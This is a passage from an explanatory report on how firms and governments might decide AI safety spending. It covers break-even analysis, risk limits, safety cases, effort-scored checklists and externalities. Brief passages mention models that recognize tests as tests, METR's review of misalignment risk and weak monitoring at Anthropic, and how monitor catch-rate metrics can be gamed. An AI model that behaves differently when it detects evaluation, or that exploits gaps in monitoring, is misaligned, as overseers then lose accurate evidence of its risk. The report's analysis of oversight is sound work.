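The filter repays its cost if the yearly chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 5,000. The monitor saves $2.4 million whatever that chance is, and the filter saves more than the monitor only if the chance is above about 1 in 2,100. When the shutdown system is also considered, the monitor is the best purchase below 1 in 2,500, the shutdown system is best between 1 in 2,500 and about 1 in 1,900, and the filter is best above that.

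So the firm only has to judge whether a catastrophe is more or less likely than about 1 in 2,000 a year, instead of estimating how likely it is. Of the three experts who disagreed by a factor of a hundred, two think it is more likely than that. Both would recommend the filter, although one's estimate of the risk is ten times the other's.

A measure's effectiveness matters as much as the probability of the catastrophe and is often no better known. If the filter removed only 5% of the risk instead of 50%, the probability would have to exceed 1 in 210 for the filter to beat the monitor. A break-even analysis should therefore report both values together, as in "the filter is the better purchase if the risk is at least 1 in 2,100 and the filter removes at least half of it".

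In an October 2025 report, RAND used this approach for public spending, exploring what would have to be true for different ways of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify their costs. According to a summary on the discussion site Society Speaks (2026), a March 2026 paper applies break-even analysis to a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI, across a range of plausible assumptions about risks, benefits and costs.

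The calculation should include a program's side benefits because they can greatly lower the reduction in risk needed to justify its cost. Suppose a program costs $10 billion a year and aims to prevent a $5 trillion catastrophe. It would have to reduce the yearly probability by 0.2 percentage points to pay for itself. If the same research also made ordinary AI products more reliable, a benefit worth $6 billion a year, a reduction of 0.08 percentage points would be enough.

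Break-even analysis works poorly when the imagined loss is very large. For a $100 trillion catastrophe, a $1 million measure that removes 1% of the risk breaks even at a probability of one in a million a year. People have no sound way to judge whether a risk they have never seen is above or below that threshold, so nearly every proposal can claim to pass. This is a practical version of the objection Weitzman's critics raised, that a large enough loss justifies any expense. Break-even analysis is most useful when people have real grounds for judging whether the probability exceeds the threshold.

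### How much to spend in total

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates what a whole society should spend, starting from the value that people place on small reductions in their own risk of death. Governments already use this value to assess safety rules. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of dying is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, that could justify spending about 5% of GDP every year, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk.

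In Jones's model, society gives up some consumption now to lower the probability that everyone dies. The best amount satisfies

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × (value of a life ÷ yearly consumption per person)

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. The formula comes from comparing the cost and benefit of a small increase in spending. If spending rises by 1%, people give up consumption equal to 1% of current spending. The risk falls by effectiveness × 1% of its current level, and each person values that reduction at its size times the value of a life. Spending is optimal when the value of this reduction equals the consumption given up.

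For a lower bound, Jones uses low values for the uncertain inputs. The effectiveness is 0.01, so 10% more spending would reduce a 1% risk only to 0.999%. The risk is 1%, and a life is worth about 180 years of consumption, or $10 million divided by roughly $55,000:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

So even if safety spending accomplishes very little, it should equal about 1.8% of consumption. In the full model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases Jones considers, even without counting the welfare of future generations. Jones told Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) that even a 1% probability of catastrophe justifies economically large measures, so nobody has to believe the probability is 90% before acting.

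The bound is proportional to each of its inputs, so a reader who thinks the risk is 0.1% gets 0.18%, and one who thinks the effectiveness is 0.1 gets 18%. The bound also depends on the period, because the calculation compares a year's spending with the risk that this spending affects. If the 1% were spread evenly over twenty years and each year's spending reduced only that year's share, the same formula would give 0.09% a year.

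A developer cannot use this result to rank its safety measures. Like the Gordon–Loeb model, Jones's model has a single variable for spending and a single number for what the spending achieves. Jones took the value of a life from a large body of economic research, but this value multiplies the benefit of every measure against the catastrophe equally, so it does not affect the ranking. The ranking depends on how effective each measure is, and the model has only an assumed figure for their overall effectiveness.

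### Fixed risk limits

A firm or regulator can set a risk limit and buy whatever it takes to stay within it, rather than weighing costs against benefits. Suppose the limit for the $10 billion catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the firm estimates its current risk at 1 in 40,000. The filter alone would reduce this to 1 in 80,000, still above the limit. Adding the shutdown system would reduce it to exactly 1 in 100,000, if the two work independently. The monitor would not help meet the limit, regardless of how much money it saves.

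This kind of rule keeps a firm from accepting a small chance of disaster in exchange for everyday savings. Many industries soften the rule by adding a middle band of tolerable risk, which a firm must still reduce as far as is reasonably practicable. Some safety standards also allow a firm to accept one risk if it has reduced another by at least as much.

One objection is that the firm needs a probability to know whether it complies. If the true starting risk was 1 in 4,000, the firm in the example would end up at 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit, while believing it had complied. Experience would not reveal the mistake, because the firm would have to operate for about 300,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that its annual risk was no higher than 1 in 100,000.

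The European code deals with this by requiring a safety margin that allows for improvements in a model after its assessment, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and people who get around the safeguards. A firm that thought its estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten would have to get the estimate down to 1 in a million. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' own frameworks often include no such margin.

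Limits for separate risks also add up. A developer with ten different catastrophic risks, each at the limit of 1 in 100,000, faces a total risk of about 1 in 10,000. Developers mostly judge each risk separately. Ziosi and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how to combine the risks, or whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable.

In AI, developers mostly set the limit on acceptable risk, whereas in aviation the regulator does. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace accepted risk thresholds back to the first analyses of nuclear systems during the Cold War. They point out that governments have not yet agreed on comparable limits for AI, and argue that deciding how much harm to human life is acceptable requires democratic deliberation. This objection to developers setting the limit would apply even if a developer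 could measure its risk perfectly.

### Choosing across several assumptions

A firm that cannot choose among the rows of the table can look for a measure that does tolerably well in all of them. One way is to calculate each measure's regret in each row, which is the loss with that measure minus the loss with the best measure for that row. Across the first three rows, the largest regret is $2.6 million for the monitor, $2.4 million for the filter and $1.4 million for the shutdown system. The shutdown system is the safest compromise, although it is not the best choice in any row.

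A RAND paper from July 2026 makes a similar argument for national policy. It sets aside the most extreme scenarios and considers futures in which AI accidents are common and costly but not catastrophic. For those futures it favors resilience measures, such as giving emergency services a way to communicate if an AI failure takes down their network, or making it possible to disconnect one system in a data center without cutting off the others. Many of these measures would be useful in more than one situation. Stronger defenses against disease, for example, help whether an outbreak comes from AI misuse or from nature. Most also work before anyone has established what caused the incident.

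Choosing this way has a drawback, because the answer depends on which futures are on the list. If the firm adds the last row of the table, where the chance is 1 in 100, the largest possible regret rises to $47.6 million for the monitor and $28.4 million for the shutdown system, but stays at $2.4 million for the filter. That one row changes the recommendation, even though the firm never had to say how plausible it was. RAND's decision to leave out the extreme scenarios has a similar effect. It is a fair choice for a paper about ordinary accidents, but it means the argument for resilience cannot be used to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe.

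A worst-case rule goes further and uses only the most pessimistic assumption. With the first three rows, it selects the filter, which has the smallest loss ($9 million) at a chance of 1 in 1,000. The rule has some appeal when the harm would be irreversible, since a firm can recover from wasting money on a filter. However, it doesn't account for what the firm would lose if the pessimistic assumption is wrong. At a chance of one in a million, the filter saves about $5,000 a year and the monitor saves $2.4 million. The rule would still select the filter, however strong the evidence for the lower chance, as long as 1 in 1,000 stays on the list.

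The rule also stops working if the firm applies it to outcomes instead of probabilities. The worst outcome is the catastrophe, which costs $10 billion under the assumptions above. None of the three measures reduces that loss, so they all score almost the same.

### Safety cases

A decision can instead be based on a safety case, in which the developer divides its argument that a system is safe enough into claims and supports each claim with evidence. Some proposals would have the developer argue that the probability of a catastrophe during a period of deployment is below an agreed threshold. Estimates like those for cyberattacks could then support one of the claims.

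Unlike a risk limit alone, a safety case can help a firm decide where to spend next. Suppose an argument depends on ten independent claims, and the firm is 99.9% confident in each of nine and 90% confident in the tenth. Its confidence in the conclusion is about 89%. Perfect evidence for the nine strong claims would increase that only to 90%, while enough evidence to make the firm 99% confident in the tenth would increase it to 98%.

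The method is demanding because a developer needs 99.99% confidence in each of ten independent claims to be 99.9% confident in a conclusion that rests on all of them. Real claims are also seldom independent. If the evidence for several of them comes from tests that a model can recognize as tests, that one flaw weakens them all.

Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit AI. Engineers developed them for mature technologies whose faults they understood. A safety case is much less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. It also cannot rule out unknown risks, so a case that is convincing about every danger it lists may still create a false sense of safety.

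METR's October 2026 review of part of Anthropic's risk report shows how much current evidence can establish. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this is correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

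METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, which limits how much anyone can learn from a reassuring result. Suppose a reader starts by thinking there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that the assessment would find a low risk 90% of the time when the risk is low. If it would also find a low risk 70% of the time when the risk is high, the finding lowers the reader's estimate only to 16%. If it would make that mistake just 10% of the time, the estimate would fall below 3%.

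For a developer with a limited budget, the grounds for METR's agreement matter as much as the agreement itself. Anthropic's safety budget did not pay for the model's limited capability, which may not last beyond the next model. The review gives Anthropic a reason to improve its monitoring and assessment methods, but it contains no estimate of how much risk either improvement would remove.

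## Do checklists scored by effort push firms toward cheap controls?

A firm that cannot estimate how much risk a measure would remove can use a checklist that someone else has rated. An effort-scored checklist rates each item by how costly or hard it is to carry out. Firms might do the cheap items, count them as progress and never reach the expensive ones. Arithmetically, such ratings can strongly favor cheap controls, but the evidence that they change what firms buy is much weaker.

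### CISA's worksheet

In 2022 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published 37 voluntary security goals for operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, schools and water systems, along with a worksheet that rated each goal's cost, impact and complexity. According to Cybersecurity Dive, an industry news site, over 40% of the goals had low cost and high impact. Only three were rated high for cost, impact and complexity: keeping unauthorized devices off the network, having outsiders test the defenses, and network segmentation (dividing a network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest).

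The current version, CISA's *Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals* (2025), has 34 goals. CISA kept the ratings but replaced "complexity" with "ease of implementation". A goal is now low-cost if it takes less than 5% of an organization's yearly security budget and high-cost if it takes more than 15%.

| | Low cost | Moderate cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High impact | 14 | 12 | 4 |
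| Moderate impact | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Low impact | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The share of low-cost, high-impact goals is still 41%. Three goals again have the highest cost, impact and difficulty: outside testing, segmentation and fixing known vulnerabilities. The last replaces blocking unauthorized devices, which CISA now considers moderate in cost.

Because 30 of the 34 goals are rated high-impact, a firm that sorts the list by its ratings is mostly sorting by cost and ease. The five goals that rank highest are rated low-cost, high-impact and simple to implement, and all five concern passwords and user accounts. Fixing known vulnerabilities ranks near the bottom, although prompt updates have one of the best records in insurance claims.

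The impact rating also leaves out how much a goal reduces the probability of harm. A goal rates "high" if it helps prevent harm severe enough to stop the organization from carrying out its mission, so a control that cuts the probability of that harm by 20 percentage points can get the same rating as one that cuts it by 0.2 percentage points.

The cost ratings are also flawed, because CISA defines them as shares of a firm's budget but publishes a single rating per goal for all firms. A $50,000 segmentation project would take 25% of a $200,000 budget, which is a high cost, but only 0.5% of a $10 million budget, which is a low one.

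Taken literally, the ratings also mean that a firm starting from nothing can't complete the list on one year's budget. The four high-cost goals would take at least 60% of the budget and the 14 moderate-cost goals at least 70%, for a total of at least 130%. Such a firm has to choose among the goals, and the ratings are the obvious way to choose.

CISA partly guards against firms neglecting expensive goals by asking them to do a cost-benefit analysis for any goal they may skip, especially a costly one, and to count the lost revenue, staff time and equipment that the goal could save. It also does not tell firms to divide impact by cost. But its list omits some expensive measures. CISA considers zero trust, a design in which no user or device is trusted by default, very effective, but left it out because many small organizations would struggle with it.

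### What the arithmetic implies

Suppose a firm scores impact and effort from 1 to 5 and ranks controls by impact divided by effort.

| | Cost | Loss avoided | Loss avoided per dollar | Impact | Effort | Impact ÷ effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small control | $10,000 | $50,000 | $5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Large control | $500,000 | $5 million | $10 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The small control scores better, although the large one avoids twice as much loss per dollar. This happens because the scale shrinks the difference in benefit more than the difference in cost. The large control costs 50 times as much and gets five times the effort score, but it avoids 100 times as much loss and gets only two and a half times the impact score.

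This mistake can be expensive. A firm with $500,000 that buys the small control first has $490,000 left, too little for the large one. It avoids $50,000 of loss when it could have avoided $5 million. Even if it found 49 more controls as good as the small one, it would avoid only $2.5 million in total.

Subtracting effort from impact, as Barnir and colleagues did with their experts' ratings, gives the same wrong order (1 against 0). On a five-point scale, an expensive control with an effort score of 5 can never outrank a cheap one with an effort score of 1 under either rule. The expensive control's best possible ratio is 5 ÷ 5 = 1, which only ties with the cheap control's worst possible ratio of 1 ÷ 1 = 1. If the large control avoided $500 million instead of $5 million, its impact score would still be 5.

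The error can also favor expensive controls, because the top effort score has no upper limit either. A $5 million control that avoids $6 million of loss would also score 5 and 5, tying with the large control in the table, although it avoids only $1.20 of loss per dollar spent. Which error is more common depends on the score bands and the controls the firm is considering.

### What firms do with checklists

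The closest match to this worry is LEED, a certificate for environmentally friendly buildings that builders earn by collecting points. A USA Today analysis of 7,100 certified commercial buildings, summarized by the city planning site Planetizen, found that designers favored points they could win through simple purchases and avoided labor-intensive options. However, a LEED certificate helps market a building, whereas CISA's goals are voluntary and come with no certificate, so firms have less reason to collect easy points.

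A firm can still meet easy goals to impress its own managers. CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals (CPGs)*, the earlier version of the list, included a goal of holding at least one "pizza party" or similar event a year for the staff who run office computers and the staff who run industrial equipment. The event makes sense because the two groups often work together badly. But a firm that reports how many goals it has met gets as much credit for the party as for segmenting its network.

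Security professionals give a less cynical account. Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, in *Above and Beyond*, surveyed 40 who worked with mandatory security standards, mostly in government, information technology and education. Of these, 37 said their organizations had added controls that they believed the standards did not require. Some of these additions take a lot of work. Twenty organizations had staff hunting for intruders who had already got past the defenses, and 26 used tools that detect and investigate suspicious activity on individual computers.

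The most common reason for adding a control was a security incident, which 21 participants mentioned without being asked. Twenty said budget limits were a key factor. One said organizations with little funding need to start with basic or inexpensive measures, such as reviewing who has privileged access, and another complained that their employer had "bought trash solutions from the lowest bidder."

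This is evidence against the idea that firms complete a checklist and stop. But people who care about security were more likely to answer the survey, and half of the participants worked for organizations with more than 1,000 employees. The survey is therefore weak evidence about small firms that have a worksheet and nobody to argue for the harder items.

### Cheap versions of expensive controls

A firm can also save money by adopting a control in name only. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) call this symbolic adoption in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* and compare it to a house with an alarm sticker but no alarm. A hospital might install a security system without connecting it to its other systems or training staff to use it. It could then tick the item on a checklist for much less than the full cost.

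Angst and colleagues studied over 5,000 US hospitals and 938 data breaches from 2005 to 2013. They found that security investments reduced breaches over time only in hospitals they classified as substantive adopters, which build new practices into their daily work. Symbolic adopters tended to be older, smaller and for-profit. Having more security technology did not directly reduce breaches, contrary to what the researchers expected.

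However, the researchers inferred which hospitals were adopting controls symbolically, rather than observing it. Their statistical model sorted hospitals into two groups by how their likelihood of a breach changed over time, and used the hospitals' characteristics to predict the group. Because the breaches help define the groups, a difference in breaches between them is not very surprising. Hospitals in the symbolic group might also have had less money or less skilled staff. The study supports the claim that the same spending achieves different results in different hospitals better than it supports the claim that some hospitals were pretending.

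An organization can sincerely adopt everything on a checklist and still have security gaps. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues read three mandatory US standards line by line, one each for tax data, card payments and the electric grid. They identified 148 security concerns that could arise in an organization that followed the standards to the letter. Experts who worked with the standards reviewed 49 of these, confirming 36, judging another ten plausible and rejecting three.

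All four experts had seen auditors use the standards as literal checklists. The paper also cites the retailer Target, which auditors certified under the card-payment standard in September 2013, two months before a massive breach. These standards require every item and do not rate effort, so they give firms no reason to prefer one item to another. But these examples show that a completed list can be a poor measure of the remaining risk.

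### How AI companies score

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary AI safety commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, and companies ranged from 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI). Scores varied much more between items and commitments than between companies.

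| Item or commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Joining a forum for sharing information | 100% |
| Reporting what a model can do | 100% |
| Labeling AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Sharing information with other companies | 56% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |
| Sharing information with government | 12.5% |
| Helping citizens understand AI | 0% |

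These scores only partly fit a preference for cheap measures. Joining a forum costs little and every company did it, while protecting a model's weights from theft is expensive and 11 companies scored zero on it. But supporting a program that explains AI to the public should also be cheap for a large company, and none got credit for it.

The low score for weight security may also reflect how little companies disclose. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published about themselves, so a company with strong protection could still score zero if it published too little about it. Companies may have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret. Secrecy is probably not the whole explanation, though, because at least one company had published enough to earn the point for each of the three weight-security items.

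Some of the companies also largely do not develop models, so they have few weights to protect, yet they received no points for weight security. Companies that made no audio or image models, however, automatically received the points for labeling. This raised the labeling average, which was 84% among the eight companies that did make such models. The gap between 92% and 17% therefore exaggerates the difference in what companies do.

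*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 safety frameworks from AI developers against 65 weighted criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would score 54%.

The median score for governance was only 20%, about the same as for measures that treat the risks directly (21%). The median for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. If companies chose whatever was cheapest, they should have done better on governance, where many of the criteria require little more than a clear assignment of responsibility.

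Money is probably not the main obstacle here. A large developer can easily afford a risk officer's salary, but an officer with real authority could delay a release. A precise commitment can also create legal exposure. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives companies a reason to write "may consider" instead of "will". The scores cover only what companies had written down, so a company could do more or less than it promised.

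Visibility may influence firms' choice of controls more than cost does. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) cites 2022 figures showing that 76% of large companies reported making ethics commitments, employing ethics staff or speaking publicly on the subject. Only 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% reported keeping an incident log. Such a log is inexpensive, but outsiders rarely see it, and its contents may be embarrassing.

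### Activity that does not reduce risk

In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (July 2026), Simons and Broniatowski tested how easily a company can appear to be doing safety work. They had a language model play four roles at a lender, from senior executive to the employee responsible for one system. In each role, the model had to apply the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, to problems such as staff relying too heavily on an AI system. A language model then scored the 120 responses.

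All 120 responses turned the framework into activities suited to the role, so all would have earned full marks on a checklist that scored whether the company had applied the framework. But only 57 would have improved the company's ability to notice problems and act on them, and only 22 included a plausible way of reducing risk.

The results also depended on the role and the type of system. All 30 of the senior executive's responses improved the company's ability to act, compared with three of the 30 from the employee responsible for the system, partly because the scoring required a connection to somebody with the authority to make changes. Seventeen of 60 responses plausibly reduced the risk from a conventional model that scored loan applications, compared with five of 60 for an AI assistant that worked alongside loan staff.

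A language model simulated the employees, so these numbers can't be used to estimate how much compliance work is wasted. Simons and Broniatowski point out that the simulated staff knew their company unusually well. Real staff might do worse, or might find practical solutions that a language model would not produce.

### Do the ratings cause the behavior?

None of these studies isolates the effect of effort ratings. The hospitals, the White House commitments and the developers' frameworks had no such ratings, and the survey of security professionals did not cover them. A firm that buys cheap controls after reading CISA's worksheet might have bought the same ones without it, since managers can see prices for themselves.

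Points can affect behavior. LEED buildings cluster just above the scores that earn each level of certificate, which strongly suggests that builders aim for those scores. Some builders may improve their buildings to reach them, but the clustering does not show that a cost rating would make builders choose cheaper improvements.

An experiment could settle the question fairly easily. CISA offers its worksheet through a free assessment tool. CISA could show the cost and ease ratings to a random half of the organizations using the tool, hide them from the rest, and a year later compare which goals each group has met. If the ratings push firms toward cheap controls, the group that saw them should have met more of the low-cost goals and fewer of the others.

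The 2025 revision offers a weaker test. CISA lowered the cost rating for blocking unauthorized devices from high to moderate. If ratings matter, adoption of that goal should rise faster than that of goals whose ratings stayed the same. But CISA also reorganized and reworded the list, so a researcher would have to separate the effect of the new rating from the effects of those changes.

A low price does not guarantee adoption either. CISA removed three goals as separate items because few organizations adopted them or because they overlapped with others. One of the three, among the cheapest controls possible, was to publish a small text file on a website telling outsiders how to report a security flaw.

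### Why starting with cheap controls can be right

CISA meant small organizations to use the ratings this way. In Axios' *CISA outlines cyber fixes critical infrastructure can afford to fix*, Eric Goldstein, then a senior CISA official, describes a water utility or school district that can afford only the high-impact, low-cost goals this quarter. The checklist at least shows such an organization where to start.

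The advice makes sense for an organization with few defenses. Suppose a school district has a yearly security budget of $60,000. By CISA's definition, a low-cost goal would cost the district less than $3,000, so all 14 low-cost, high-impact goals would cost less than $42,000. A single high-cost goal would cost at least $9,000. The Israeli business survey that Gandal and colleagues analyzed also suggests that basic controls together can prevent many incidents.

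Easy controls also start working sooner. CISA's simple goals take up to a few months to put in place, and its complex ones usually take about a year or longer. If two controls would each avoid $120,000 of loss a year, one that is ready after two months avoids $100,000 in the first year, while one that takes 12 months avoids none. Speed matters even more for an AI developer that replaces its models every few months, unless the slower control also protects later models.

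The case for cheap controls is weaker once a firm has them. The school district could finish its 14 goals within a year, and if it then kept choosing cheap items, it would never segment its network. CISA asks organizations to repeat the worksheet after 12 months, which would be a good time to reconsider the expensive goals they postponed.

The defense that cheap controls are a sensible start on a small budget hardly applies to the largest AI developers. They can afford expensive measures, and some of their worst possible losses have no cheap remedy. The defense therefore does not excuse a large developer that joins every forum and publishes every report but leaves its weights easy to steal.

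### Scoring without the bias

As with Barnir and colleagues' ratings, the simplest remedy is to replace the scores with dollar ranges. Suppose the small control costs $8,000 to $12,000 and avoids $20,000 to $100,000 of loss, while the large one costs $400,000 to $700,000 and avoids $2 million to $8 million. Each dollar spent would avoid $1.70 to $12.50 of loss with the small control and $2.90 to $20 with the large one, so the firm can't be sure which has the better rate of return. But the large control is worth at least $1.3 million after costs and the small one at most $92,000, so a firm that can afford only one should choose the large one.

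If a firm prefers scores, it can use the same scale for cost and benefit, add a point each time the amount doubles, and set no maximum. If $10,000 scores zero, the scores are as follows.

| | Cost score | Benefit score | Benefit − cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small control | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Large control | 6 | 9 | 3 |

The large control now correctly ranks first. Subtraction works on this scale because each point is a doubling, so a difference of 3 means the control avoids losses of about eight times its cost. Rounding can still reverse the order of controls with similar scores, since it can shift each difference by up to one point, or a factor of two. The scores measure only the return per dollar, so a firm still has to check which set of controls fits its budget.

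Requiring a minimum score on key items can prevent easy points from hiding a serious gap. IBM, for example, scored 53% overall on the White House commitments despite scoring zero on weight security. Simons and Broniatowski avoid this problem in part of their scoring by using the lowest of four component scores instead of the average. But a checklist should set minimums only for items that prevent severe losses. If every item had one, a firm would have to complete low-value items before it could get credit for segmenting its network.

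Scores should also depend on how well a control works. Dotan and colleagues propose a five-point scale for AI risk management, with evaluators giving evidence for each score. Evaluators judge how completely a company covers the recommended activities, how reliably it carries them out, and how many kinds of people it consults. They can also mark an item as not applicable, which would have avoided the inconsistency between labeling and weight security. But the scale measures a company's processes, not how much harm those processes prevent.

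An AI developer can score its monitoring by multiplying the tested catch rate by the share of activity monitored, as in the capacity formula for human review. A developer that monitors 40% of its agents' activity with a catch rate of 90% would score 36%, but it would get full marks on a simple checklist for having a monitor. Raising the catch rate to 99% would increase the score only to about 40%, while monitoring all activity at the existing catch rate would increase it to 90%.

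Dotan and colleagues warn that any such measure is subject to Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. A team that chooses its own test cases can raise its catch rate by choosing easy ones and raise its coverage by leaving difficult activity out of the total. The developer should therefore have people outside the team choose the test cases and decide what counts as activity.

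## Does a firm's best ranking match society's?

Even an accurate score depends on whose losses it counts. A firm normally counts its own losses, such as repairs, refunds, lawsuits, fines and lost customers. Harm to anyone else is an externality, and the firm has a financial reason to prevent it only if somebody makes the firm pay. In *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), the White House's Council of Economic Advisers warned that firms may therefore rationally spend less on cybersecurity than is best for society.

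### A $10 billion accident at a $1 billion firm

An AI developer faces a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost $10 billion, so the expected loss is $100 million. Each $20 million it spends on safety divides the probability by e, or about 2.7. With spending z in millions of dollars, society wants to minimize

100·exp(−z/20) + z

The last dollar spent prevents one dollar of loss when 5·exp(−z/20) = 1. This gives z = 20·ln 5, or about $32 million, which lowers the yearly chance of the accident to 0.2%.

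Now suppose the developer is worth only $1 billion. The accident would bankrupt it, and victims or taxpayers would bear the other $9 billion, because limited liability means shareholders can lose only what they invested. The developer's own expected loss is only $10 million, and its first dollar of safety spending saves it 50 cents, so its best choice is to spend nothing.

| Most the firm can lose | Firm's best spending | Remaining chance of the accident | Society's expected loss plus the spending |
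|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0 | 1% | $100 million |
| $2 billion | $0 | 1% | $100 million |
| $3 billion | $8 million | 0.67% | $75 million |
| $5 billion | $18 million | 0.4% | $58 million |
| $10 billion | $32 million | 0.2% | $52 million |

Once a firm spends anything, the risk it leaves is inversely proportional to its share of the loss. The firm with $5 billion to lose bears half of the loss, so it leaves twice the risk that society would choose, even though it spends 57% of the ideal amount. A safety budget can therefore look fairly close to the right size while the remaining risk is far too high.

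The largest developers could pay for this accident. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, though it had also committed roughly $800 billion to computing. A $1 trillion catastrophe would still be far beyond the company's means. If it could lose only that $131 billion, it would bear 13% of the loss and accept nearly eight times as much risk as society would.

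A rich firm also has little financial reason to prevent harm that no court would hold it responsible for, or that nobody could trace to it.

### Adding other people's losses to Gordon–Loeb

In 2015, Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou extended the Gordon–Loeb model to include externalities, the losses a breach causes to others. They add these to the firm's own losses and look for the best level of spending given the total. The 37% ceiling then applies to the larger sum, so the most a firm should spend, from society's point of view, rises by 37% of the expected external loss. Their article, *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, is also part of a University of Maryland report, *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015).

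If the $1 billion developer counts only its own expected loss, its spending ceiling is $3.7 million. Including the other $90 million of expected loss raises the ceiling to $37 million, a little above the $32 million that is best for society.

The best level of spending can rise by more than this fixed percentage, which applies only to the ceiling. The firm with $2 billion to lose spends nothing and ignores $80 million of expected loss. The best amount for society is $32 million, which is 40% of the loss the firm ignores.

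Using the extension requires estimating the external loss and how much of it the firm already pays for. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, examined legal cases to gauge the size of these losses and how much of them the legal system makes firms bear.

### How the order changes

If every incident cost outsiders nine times what it cost the firm, the firm would spend too little but would still rank its measures correctly. The firm's ranking differs from society's because some measures mainly protect the firm's revenue while others mainly protect outsiders. In this invented example, each measure costs $1 million a year.

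| Measure | Firm's own loss avoided | Other people's loss avoided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor for failures that interrupt paying customers | $4.0 million | $0.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Human review of an agent's actions | $2.5 million | $3.0 million | $5.5 million |
| Filter for dangerous requests | $0.5 million | $9.0 million | $9.5 million |

The firm ranks the measures in the order listed, and society's ranking is the reverse. With $1 million to spend, the firm buys the monitor instead of the measure that would prevent more than twice as much harm. It would not buy the filter even with money to spare, because the filter saves the firm only half of what it costs.

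If the firm had to pay 6% of other people's losses, the filter would be worth buying. But the filter would rank first only if the firm had to pay more than about 41%. A liability rule can therefore make a measure profitable, but a firm with a tight budget may still not buy it because other measures rank higher.

Limited liability also shifts a firm's ranking toward measures that make incidents rarer and away from those that make them smaller. An earlier example compared a control that halves the number of incidents with one that caps each loss at $1 million. With a tail index of 1.1, the first saves society $550,000 a year and the second saves $794,000. For a firm that goes bankrupt at $10 million, the savings are only $235,000 and $163,000, because the firm would never have paid for the largest losses that the cap prevents. Any firm with less than about $129 million to lose would choose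 the first control.

Some protection also just diverts attacks to somebody else, a case that Farrow and Szanton's extensions include. The firm avoids its full loss from each diverted attack, but society gains nothing if the next victim loses as much.

### Who pays in an AI supply chain

Many AI products involve two firms, one that builds the model and one that uses it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, from October 2026, Nikita Tsoy models how much each would invest in safety if it cared only about profit. In the paper, one provider sells language model access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use the model to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency loses business or pays a fine. The provider pays nothing directly, but it can charge higher fees for a safer model.

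The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates its fee, adds whatever training is still needed to reach the total that is best for it, and chooses how much to sell. If that total is 100 units of safety and the provider supplies 60, the agency adds 40. If the provider supplies 80, the agency adds only 20, so customers are no safer until the provider supplies more than 100.

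The provider may invest too little because it pays the whole cost of its training and gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a provider charges flat subscriptions, wins half the gains in each negotiation, and has to quadruple its training to double the effect. Tsoy's formulas imply that it does about a quarter of the training that would maximize the industry's total profit, as long as the agencies still add some of their own. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for more training, but each one negotiates alone.

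Competition pushes the agencies the other way, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. It counts those customers as a gain, but for the industry, the rivals' losses cancel that gain. Under the formulas, when ten agencies sell moderately similar services, each can aim for twice the safety level that maximizes industry profit, and about 3% more than the level that maximizes profits and consumers' benefits together. But neither benchmark includes the harm that accidents do to consumers, so the agencies are not necessarily aiming for too much safety. More competition does not always increase safety, because as the number of agencies grows, each sells less and has less reason to invest.

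Tsoy also works out what a government could do.

| Policy | Effect on safety | Effect on profits |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for the agencies | Rises if the standard is above what they would choose | Can rise or fall; if it is too strict, agencies stop using the model |
| Minimum standard for the provider | Rises only if the provider must do more than the agencies want in total | A moderate standard raises industry profit; too strict a one drives the provider out |
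| Fines for accidents | Rises | Fall |
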